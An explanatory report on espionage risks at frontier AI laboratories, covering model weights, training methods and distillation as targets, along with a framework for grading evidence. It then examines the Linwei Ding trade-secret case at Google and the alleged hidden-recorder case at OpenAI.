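# State espionage and nuclear-weapons risks at frontier AI laboratories

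## What AI laboratories hold and how claims about spying can be judged

Frontier AI laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Foreign states have obvious reasons to want what these companies own, and the companies have started to prepare for attempts to steal it. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) covers OpenAI's reported hiring from the CIA. It also cites the chief executive of Strider, an intelligence firm, who says states now target big technology companies much as they target other countries.

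The same models also bear on nuclear weapons. A model may contain information that would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Armed forces may use AI to judge whether an attack is under way. Nuclear powers may react badly if a rival seems about to gain a large lead in AI.

### What a state might want

A laboratory's most valuable possession is its model weights, a very large file of numbers set during training. Training passes huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts these numbers until the outputs improve. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), describes the weights as an AI developer's crown jewels because they embody the data, methods and computing power used in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers. According to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), they can also remove its safeguards, many of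 which are in the weights themselves.

Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids paying for the training and research that produced it, which together cost more than the usual headline figures. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. But the training run that produces a named model follows a long period of experimentation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research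 compute (the processing power for developing models) in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificially generated training data and other research.

Running the model is a separate bill, and theft does nothing to reduce it, because every answer takes work on specialised chips. For one user the cost is trivial. RAND put it in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process, which comes to less than $7 for a million words. For millions of users it is one of the largest costs in the industry. The research group Epoch AI estimates, from press reports, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and another $2.7 billion on running its models. A state that stole Anthropic's weights would skip the first sum and face its own version of the second,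 depending on how much work it wanted the model to do. (Both sums have probably grown a lot since. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 alone was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).)

A thief's supply of chips also limits what it can do with a stolen model, however much it spends. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once, where an agent is a copy of a frontier model working through a task. A country that stole a model but had few of those chips could run few agents, however good the model.

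This makes some motives for theft weaker than they look. Banerjee, in the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, since it lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee also suspects that a released model is worth little if freely downloadable ones are only a couple of months behind it. *AI Security Priorities* has a much higher figure for the possible loss, "potentially years" of technological advantage. I

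t matters a great deal which model the thief gets. Laboratories use new models internally before they sell them, and a model that speeds up AI research itself would help a lagging country most in exactly that period. Banerjee imagines one that multiplies the pace of research by five.

A stolen model also becomes outdated, and a state cannot learn how to build the next one from the weights alone. For that it needs the training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the work on weights, defines these broadly as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief can use stolen weights at once, while a stolen method improves every model the thief trains afterwards,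 provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Methods are also much harder to secure, because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that even some of the most important ones could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

Some laboratories also design their own chips and data centres. Those designs matter most to a state that cannot buy enough of the best hardware and has to get more out of what it can make. Company plans are less valuable, but knowing which research directions a leading laboratory has backed or dropped could save a rival part of the search that takes up most of the research budget. It is unclear how much it would save. Denain and Wu expected companies that follow the leaders to use a larger share of their compute on final training runs. Of the two Chinese companies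 they examined, MiniMax fitted the prediction (about 23%, against OpenAI's 10%), but Z.ai did not (12%).

### Three routes to these assets

A state can steal files by breaking into a company's network or through an employee who copies data out without permission. Security specialists call both exfiltration. Weights are awkward to steal this way because the file for a frontier model runs to terabytes and a company can keep it on a few closely watched machines. A document describing a training method is much smaller and may be on dozens of laptops. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are meant to gauge how well companies protect their weights.

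A state can also use people to spy on a laboratory. An insider threat is harm done by someone with legitimate access, whether by choice, for pay or under pressure. Other staff may unknowingly help by answering a friendly question at a conference or hiring an applicant with a false identity. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human spying as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability.

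A state can also learn from a model's public service, without a break-in or a recruit. Anyone with an account can ask a model questions in bulk and train another model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, produces an imitation of the model without taking its weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that US security agencies accuse Chinese AI companies of using distillation against American models.

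Real cases often combine these routes. When a foreign contact recruits an engineer to download design documents, the case involves both recruiting a person and taking files.

### The nuclear background

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear warheads. It also works to stop nuclear weapons and materials from spreading and prepares for emergencies such as a terrorist with a nuclear device.

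Much of what government nuclear experts know is Restricted Data, a legal category from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Department of Energy's entry *Restricted Data* defines it as all information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or removed from the category. Information can fall under this definition regardless of who wrote it down. This complicates any test of an AI model's nuclear-weapons knowledge, since a company may not be able to check a worrying answer without the government's help.

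The main obstacle to a bomb, though, has been fissile material rather than information. Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction, and an AI model that could explain weapon design perfectly would still not supply it. The US National Academies, in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), found that getting enough highly enriched uranium is the hardest step in making an improvised nuclear device. Producing it takes large industrial plants, which are beyond the reach of any terrorist group. States can build such plants, but enriching uranium still takes them a great deal of time and resources, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains.

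Knowledge matters much more, however, to a group that has already obtained finished uranium, because material is no longer the obstacle. The National Academies also judged that such a group might be able to find the expertise for a crude device. Twenty-two countries still hold at least a kilogram of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium.

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, sensors, communications and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, list the five functions that the Pentagon assigns to the American system: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing the forces and keeping them ready. The system must meet what officials call the "always/never" requirement. Forces must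 always be able to carry out a launch order from the president, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without presidential authority. These aims conflict, because anything that makes a launch easier to carry out under attack can also make a mistaken launch easier. Cortino and Murphy add that the five functions would become hard to separate in a crisis, as leaders worked under time pressure with conflicting information.

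### Six grades of evidence

Claims about spies and about AI in nuclear crises reach the public with very different kinds of support, and a news report can make a conviction and a rumour sound alike. It helps to sort the support into six grades:

- Court finding: a judge or jury has reached a conclusion after the other side had a chance to contest the evidence. It covers only what the court had to decide.
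- Criminal charge: prosecutors have made a specific accusation, often in detail, but have not yet proved it. If the accused lives abroad, a trial may never happen.
- Official statement: a government or one of its agencies says publicly that something happened. It may know far more than it can reveal, and it may also have diplomatic reasons to speak.
- Company statement: a laboratory or a security firm describes what it found. A laboratory can read its own logs, which makes it a good witness to a break-in and a weaker one to who ordered it.
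- Anonymous sources: a journalist relies on people whom readers cannot identify or question.
- Personal estimate: a named person gives a judgement or a probability without showing evidence that others could check.

The order is rough. A well-documented company statement can deserve more belief than a bare official one, and an anonymous source can be right. Official statements vary especially widely in how well they are supported. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung studied governments' public accusations over cyber operations and found that only some mentioned evidence and only a few gave a level of confidence. Even "high confidence" describes the quality of the support and does not mean proof. *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, from the security company Sophos, follows the scale used by US intelligence, on which the phrase generally means good, consistent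 reporting from several sources with few gaps.

A claim can move between grades, such as from a company statement to a criminal charge. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* uses the example of a group that the security firm Mandiant called APT1. In 2013 Mandiant attributed a hacking campaign by the group to the Chinese government, and US prosecutors later charged members of the group.

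### Four questions for an espionage case

A spying story usually contains several claims, and each gets its own grade. They concern what happened, who did it, for whom, and what was obtained.

The middle two are the easiest to confuse. Herbert Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes between tracing an intrusion to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's imaginary case, an attack on a US military computer comes through the home computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas. The man controlling her computer is a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with a Russian intelligence officer, who complained about the facility that the man then attacked. Investigators could identify the man beyond doubt and still not know whether Russia was responsible. Technical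 evidence gets weaker as investigators move from the machine to the responsible party, and they rely more on political and legal judgements.

The last question needs care for a different reason. An intruder can get into a system without taking the files stored there. For example, an intruder may reach a server that holds model weights and leave with only a list of file names.

Suppose a laboratory's logs show an engineer's account sending 300 documents about a training method to private online storage over three weekends. Investigators find the same documents on the engineer's home computer, and a jury convicts the engineer of stealing trade secrets. A newspaper then quotes two unnamed officials who say that a foreign intelligence service was behind the theft. Within days, other outlets write that the service "stole the laboratory's AI".

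A court finding supports the claims about what happened and who did it. The trial established that the engineer took 300 documents about one method. It established nothing about model weights, and nobody has shown that anyone abroad read the documents. Only the two anonymous officials support the claim that the engineer acted for a foreign government. The jury did not have to consider that claim, since ordinary trade-secret theft requires no foreign government. The engineer might equally have wanted to start a company or impress a new employer. Payments from the intelligence service, or messages from one of its officers, would strengthen the claim. A conviction for economic espionage, the US crime of stealing trade secrets with the intent or knowledge that a foreign government will benefit, would support it only partly, because the engineer could have meant to help a government that never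 asked.

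## The engineer who copied Google's AI files

That imaginary engineer closely resembles a real one, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI data centres in 2022 and 2023. During that time he took a job at one Chinese company and began planning to start another. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, and Ding is appealing against the trade-secret convictions.

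### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 after working for two American chip-design companies. He developed software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI work, run efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him authorised access to confidential documents. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding put material from these documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He uploaded the first batch on 21 May 2022 and the last on 2 May 2023.

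Published counts of the files vary a lot, partly because the investigation grew and partly because not every confidential document is a trade secret. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files when they first charged Ding, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. They later counted 1,255 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. They alleged that 2,425 of those pages contained 105 trade secrets, according to The Wire China.

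The indictment sorts the secrets into seven categories. Three cover the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip Google designs for itself, along with the machines that hold it and the software that manages it. Two cover Google's GPU machines and their software. The last two cover a network card that moves data quickly between computers. Together, the files describe how Google makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

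None of the seven categories covers model weights. Ding's job also gave him access to confidential information about Google's AI models, but 14,000 pages of text and screenshots could not have held the weights of a frontier model.

It is hard to say how much the files would have helped anyone in China. Designs for TPU software are of limited use to a company that has no TPUs. Technical staff at one Chinese company that considered hiring Ding raised this concern with a recruiter, saying Google had built so much of its infrastructure itself that its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. The GPU files would probably have transferred more easily, because Google buys those chips from an outside supplier. They also fit Ding's later plan for a supercomputer made of Nvidia chips.

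### Two companies in China

Ding had been in touch with a recruiter in China since August 2020. From 2021 to early 2022 the recruiter introduced him to six companies, without much success. The next prospect was Rongshu, a young Beijing data security company that wanted a chief technology officer. Ding spoke to its chairman, Yuan Ye, by video in May 2022 and made his first uploads the same month. In June Rongshu offered him the job at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. The timing suggests a connection, though the first upload came before the offer.

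In an exchange from that August, included in the trial exhibits and quoted by The Wire China, Yuan asked whether Ding knew Google's internal document library and whether he could tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding replied that it would be better to discuss it when he was back, and that the documents were confidential but knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. The exchange helps the prosecution because Ding clearly knew he was not free to share the documents, but it also helps the defense because he distinguished documents from knowledge roughly as his lawyers later did.

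Ding spent almost five months in China from October 2022, while still employed by Google, and helped Rongshu look for investors. By February 2023 he and Yuan had a plan to buy a large number of Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer that could train language models. Several well-known Chinese investment firms heard the pitch in April, but none invested. One wanted more detail on the implementation. Ding left Rongshu in late April.

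He then set up his own company, Zhisuan, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that funds and trains start-ups. Prosecutors said he gave a Google vice-president as a reference, with an email address that Ding controlled, and downloaded a voice-changing program shortly before MiraclePlus was due to call. It is unclear whether the call happened. MiraclePlus accepted him and took a 7% stake. At its investor day in November 2023, Ding presented himself as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing systems on this scale. In a document from the same week, Zhisuan referred to Google's platform and wrote, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

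### Nineteen months before discovery

To guard against copying, Google logged file transfers, monitored some of them for confidential data and limited network access for employees travelling to China. Prosecutors said that using the Notes application helped Ding evade immediate detection. A colleague also scanned Ding's entry badge on three days in December 2023, so that he seemed to be in his California office when he was in China. Google had an alert for mismatches between where an employee's badge opened a door and where that employee logged in, but the indictment does not say whether it went off.

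Google did notice a later, much smaller batch. In early December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, and the security team suspected that he was planning to change jobs and take colleagues with him. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December, when it was one in the morning where Ding was. He said that he had no other job and was not looking for one, then signed a statement that he had deleted any Google documents in his possession. The investigator closed the case without learning of the thousand or so files Ding had uploaded earlier.

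Ding still had the files. He downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement.

On 29 December Google's security staff received a tip about Ding's presentation in Beijing. They then searched the activity logs and found his uploads from 2022 and 2023. The first upload had been in the logs for more than nineteen months, but nobody had a reason to look for it before the tip. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, and the FBI searched his home on 6 January.

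### The two offences

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they raised this to seven counts and added seven counts of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each category of secrets.

Theft of trade secrets and economic espionage both require prosecutors to prove that the defendant knowingly took a trade secret without permission. For theft, they must also prove that the defendant meant someone other than the owner to profit from it, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. For economic espionage, they must instead prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality", which roughly means a body that a foreign government controls. Each theft count carries up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, and each espionage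 count up to 15 years and $5 million, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Before the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the espionage charge did not apply because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft and Ding had not disclosed the secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). The law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and the benefit to the foreign government could be strategic or reputational rather than financial.

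So even if all fourteen convictions had survived, they would not have shown that a Chinese intelligence service directed Ding.

### The evidence of benefit to China's government

The prosecution relied on Ding's own plans and sales pitches. In November 2023 he circulated a presentation that cited Chinese government policies on AI and computing infrastructure. In December he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme, a state scheme that rewards people for bringing research from abroad. He wrote that his product would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. A Zhisuan memo from the same month listed government agencies and universities among the customers the company hoped to serve.

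Prosecutors also told the jury that Ding meant to help two state-controlled bodies by working on an AI supercomputer and custom chips. According to The Wire China, Ding reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would put 10 million yuan into Zhisuan if the founder of MiraclePlus also took part. He named the state-owned supercomputing company Sugon and a think tank belonging to China's industry ministry as prospective customers.

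Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. A founder who quotes national policy to Chinese investors may only be trying to raise money. Chhabria made much the same point in 2025, when he called it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government rather than himself. Plans to supply state bodies are better evidence, because a state-owned company that gets a supercomputer benefits whatever the seller's motive.

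The defence argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, and that Ding had taken notes to remember his own work. It also argued that, like many engineers in Silicon Valley, he had been preparing a start-up before leaving his job. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone, or even opened the files after uploading them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes his lawyer, Grant Fondo, telling the jury that Ding had apparently "intended to do stuff that he never actually did".

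Ding's application to MiraclePlus casts some doubt on the claim that nothing reached China. In August 2023 he uploaded a product video for the application, and a MiraclePlus executive watched it. Prosecutors said the product in the video was Google's. If so, a Chinese investor saw some of Google's technology, although a demonstration reveals far less than a set of design documents.

### A verdict and its partial reversal

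After deliberating for three hours, the jury found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts on 29 January 2026, the first convictions for economic espionage related to AI. The next day, Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI assistant director, said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". His statement went further than the verdict, since the jury only had to find that Ding intended or knew of a benefit.

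The Justice Department had wanted a strong case of this kind after a run of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. Chhabria was already uneasy in April 2025, when he said at a hearing that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

Ding's main objection after the trial concerned timing. The theft counts covered June 2022 to April 2023, but his dealings with state bodies came in autumn 2023, after the copying had ended. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that when Ding took the files, he intended to benefit the Chinese state or knew that he would.

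At a hearing in June 2026, prosecutors argued that a reasonable jury could trace Ding's plan to work with state bodies as far back as May 2022. They also argued that his download of the files in December 2023, by which time he was courting those bodies, was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April 2023 and that the prosecution had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft. Fondo said that prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

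Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August, for reasons that went beyond a technicality. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as finding no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in the government. He wrote that even by late 2023, the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". A better-argued prosecution might therefore have lost as well.

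The distinction is debatable. Someone who sells to a government usually expects the government to benefit from the purchase, and in 2025 Chhabria had let the espionage charges go to trial largely because Ding planned to sell to public bodies. But prosecutors have to meet a much lower standard before a trial than after one. The acquittal means that they did not prove the intent beyond reasonable doubt, and it does not establish that Ding lacked it.

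The theft convictions have stronger support. The jury rejected the argument that the documents were not trade secrets, and Chhabria found the evidence of theft sufficient. But in the August ruling he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

### Sentence and sanctions

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a fine and nearly $190,000 to cover Google's losses. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. In October Ding was appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's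 *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment vehicles linked to MiraclePlus, barring Americans from investing in them. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that China strongly opposed the sanctions. The law behind them targets foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets, so the State Department did not need to show that the Chinese government gained anything. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) described Ding as an engineer convicted of economic espionage, although the judge had overturned those convictions two months earlier.

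## The hidden recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that the company's executives used. Prosecutors have charged him with only one count of intercepting oral communications, though several headlines have called him an alleged or suspected spy. Ding, by contrast, stood trial for economic espionage. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent.

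### The alleged plan

Alfozan, 35, became a legal US resident in September 2020 and joined OpenAI in July 2025. He had previously worked at Meta, according to the LinkedIn profile cited in Combs (2026), *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*. At OpenAI he was an engineer on a product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

Most of the public evidence comes from an FBI agent's affidavit supporting the criminal complaint. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the affidavit in detail. About six weeks before the recorder appeared, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI agent that OpenAI staff use for everyday office tasks which meeting rooms held six or more people, which ones hosted important meetings, and where external partners would usually meet. Only executives and their assistants could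 book the room where the recorder turned up. They used it for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials and business partners.

Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to design a recorder. The user asked for continuous recording, live listening and an encrypted memory card, and later for a second and a third unit. The FBI connects the account to Alfozan because it contained references to his own chatbot account and the two accounts shared identifiers and internet addresses. The complaint does not charge his wife.

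Security cameras showed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September. On 28 September he was there from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m., and the recorder's software dates from the same day. OpenAI believes he installed the device around that date. Staff found it around 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the television.

The room had no camera, so OpenAI added one. On 5 October it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. The same day he left a bag in a printer room, where security staff searched it and found his wallet, his ID and a second recording board from the same manufacturer. They kept the board. Alfozan collected the bag the next day and then complained in writing that someone had stolen a credit card, about $500 in cash, headphones and a few other things, but he did not mention a recording board. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

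The video and the second board are the strongest parts of this evidence. Alfozan had no permission to use the room, and an innocent explanation would have to cover both why he went in and why he looked behind that particular television. The earlier footage is weaker because it shows him only near the room. The chatbot prompts would be very damaging if a jury accepted that he wrote them, but the defence could dispute this because the account was in someone else's name. Questions about meeting rooms are ordinary in a large office, though the one about external partners is harder to explain as a search for a place to work.

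### What prosecutors have to prove

The charge comes from the federal Wiretap Act and carries up to five years in prison. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the offence as "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications. An attempt is therefore enough, so prosecutors do not have to show that the recorder picked up any conversation. They also do not have to show who would have listened or, as an economic espionage charge would require, that a foreign government stood to benefit.

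The complaint does not explain what Alfozan might have wanted to do with any recordings, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). A foreign government would be interested in an AI company's leadership meetings, but so would a competitor, an investor, or an employee who wanted to know what the executives were planning.

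Officials were less restrained in the press release. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, talked about protecting American intellectual property "from foreign threats". Kash Patel, the FBI director, called the protection of American AI innovation one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, said the arrest showed his office's efforts against people "who seek to steal our technology, as alleged in the complaint". None of these statements adds evidence of a foreign sponsor, and the charge is not theft. The government may know more than it has made public, and its investigation was still open in late November.

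Federal prosecutors in the same district have brought a quite different Saudi spying case before. The Department of Justice's complaint accused two former Twitter employees and a third man, Ahmed Almutairi, of acting as unregistered agents of Saudi Arabia. It alleged that Almutairi worked under the kingdom's "direction and control". The two employees allegedly gave Saudi officials private information about Twitter users, including dissidents, according to the department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. Prosecutors also accused one of the employees, Ahmad Abouammo, of giving the FBI false documents about payments from a Saudi official.

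That case involved an alleged sponsor, a delivery and money, but none of the reported filings against Alfozan alleges that Saudi Arabia requested, paid for or received a recording.

### Whether anyone heard anything

It is unclear whether the recorder ever captured a conversation. OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card, but according to the affidavit, "none of the files on it could be recovered or decrypted". The company and the Justice Department have described the contents as encrypted, but the affidavit states only that they "may have been".

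Encrypted files would suggest that the device had stored something, while damaged or unreadable files might contain nothing of interest. The prompts about encrypting the card make encryption more likely, but they do not show that the recorder worked.

The prompts also included a request for live listening. If that feature worked, someone could have heard a meeting without the card, so the unreadable files do not rule out eavesdropping. No reported filing includes a claim that anyone listened live.

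OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. This is the company's own statement about an unfinished investigation, but OpenAI is well placed to check its own access logs. The statement doesn't address overheard conversations, which are the main danger of a hidden microphone. Executives in that room discussed research, product plans and dealings with governments. If someone can learn a training method from one overheard phone call, as RAND's experts thought, they could in principle learn several from a recorder in the right room. This recorder was probably in place for only about two days before staff found it.

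### The alleged Saudi contacts

Most of the public evidence about Saudi Arabia comes from the bail dispute over whether Alfozan would flee. Prosecutors said he was in frequent contact on WhatsApp with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED. The filing does not name the royal, who was allegedly recruiting him for a planned Saudi AI initiative. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed Alfozan more than the US did. Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors took as agreement.

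A job offer from a government is legal, and an engineer with OpenAI on his CV would get such offers without stealing anything. The messages still suggest a possible motive, since inside information might have made Alfozan more valuable to a new employer. But no reported message between Alfozan and the royal mentions the recorder or OpenAI's secrets, whereas Ding's exchange with Rongshu's chairman touched on Google's internal documents.

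Prosecutors also pointed to Alfozan's one-way ticket from San Francisco to Riyadh, via Istanbul, for 12 October, three days after his arrest. He was due to travel with his wife and infant son, who left the country without him. If he bought the ticket in the summer, that would fit a planned move home to take the job, but buying it after 5 October would look much more like an escape.

The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles then offered to cover his entire bail bond. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether the offer would stand at $10 million and said it seemed "like a blank check", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The offer is good evidence that Alfozan had powerful help if he wanted to leave. It is much weaker evidence that the Saudi government was behind the recorder, because a government can support a citizen in a foreign jail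 without having sent him to spy.

### Detention and release

The defence offered to secure a bond with Alfozan's assets and the consulate's backing, according to EconoTimes' *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge* (2026). Tse denied bail on 19 October. He found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

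Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, tried again in November. His motion said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report. Prosecutors replied that the motion dismissed the seriousness of the charge and assumed "without support" that their investigation was complete. Both sides could be right, since investigators may still find a link.

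Tse changed his mind on 24 November and set a bond of $1 million. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. "The government doesn't have that." His remark at the bail hearing supports the defence, but it described what prosecutors had shown him up to that day and was not a finding that Alfozan was innocent of spying.

The bond may also have helped. Alfozan was to pay $500,000 and three long-term friends were to guarantee the rest, according to an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). If he fled, he would leave his friends with a large debt, whereas the Saudi government could easily absorb a loss of the same size.

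The bail terms confined Alfozan to his home in Millbrae, south of San Francisco, and required him to wear an ankle monitor. His trial is due to start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), a Chinese report that also draws on CNBC.

Prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release the next day, 25 November. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* quotes their argument that Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia, including extensive communications with its officials, gave him "an incentive" to leave the US. This is again an argument about flight risk, and it would apply equally if he had planted the recorder entirely for his own purposes. The court scheduled a hearing for the afternoon of 3 December. The outcome is unclear.

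### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI called the recorder a "sophisticated recording device". According to the affidavit, it was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card slot, made by Seeed, a company in Shenzhen. Seeed sells boards like this to hobbyists. The software could fairly be called sophisticated if everything requested in the prompts worked, but a chatbot seems to have helped with much of it. Nothing about the hardware points to an intelligence service, but a service might prefer a common part that nobody could trace.

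Accounts of who paid for the family's travel also vary. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought business-class tickets for Alfozan's wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of WIRED, the alleged buyer was the Saudi government, and lawyers for both sides agree that his wife left earlier than that ticket would have allowed. The Jerusalem Post reports that the government booked the flights and that a military official booked another one after the first fell through.

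These versions could all describe the same events if the official bought a replacement ticket. It is still unclear whether the official was acting for the government or as a friend of the family, and who paid for Alfozan's own seat on 12 October.

News reports also changed smaller details. The Associated Press put Alfozan near the room on about half a dozen occasions, while Gioino's account gives ten days. The Jerusalem Post said the recorder had worked for several days, but nobody has shown that it worked at all. A KQED photo caption says that footage from 5 October shows Alfozan planting the device, but OpenAI had found it five days earlier, and the room had no camera when it was planted. This is the most serious of the three mistakes, because footage of Alfozan planting the device would nearly settle the case.

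Some headlines went beyond the charge. KQED called Alfozan an "Alleged OpenAI Spy" and Combs's article described him as "suspected of spying", although both appeared after Tse had said there was no spy story. *Saudi national accused of bugging OpenAI executive conference room to be freed* (Compton, 2026) kept to the alleged act. Dunya News' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device* (2026) ran a Reuters story about the arrest under a mismatched summary, which was about Saudi authorities reporting an attack on an OpenAI engineer.

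Senior officials, not journalists, introduced the spying theme when they announced the arrest and presented it as a counterintelligence success. "Spy" is also an easy word for someone who hides a microphone, but in a story about a Saudi citizen and an AI company, most readers will take it to mean that he worked for Saudi Arabia.

### OpenAI's claim that its models found him

OpenAI also said it had identified the employee who planted the device by using its own models "to understand the device and where it had come from", but it did not explain how the models helped.

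A model could plausibly have done this in several ways. It could have found the build date of the recorder's software, then compared that date with camera footage or searched the office agent's records for people who had asked about executive meeting rooms. Current models can help with all of this, and so could a human investigator with the same records and more time.

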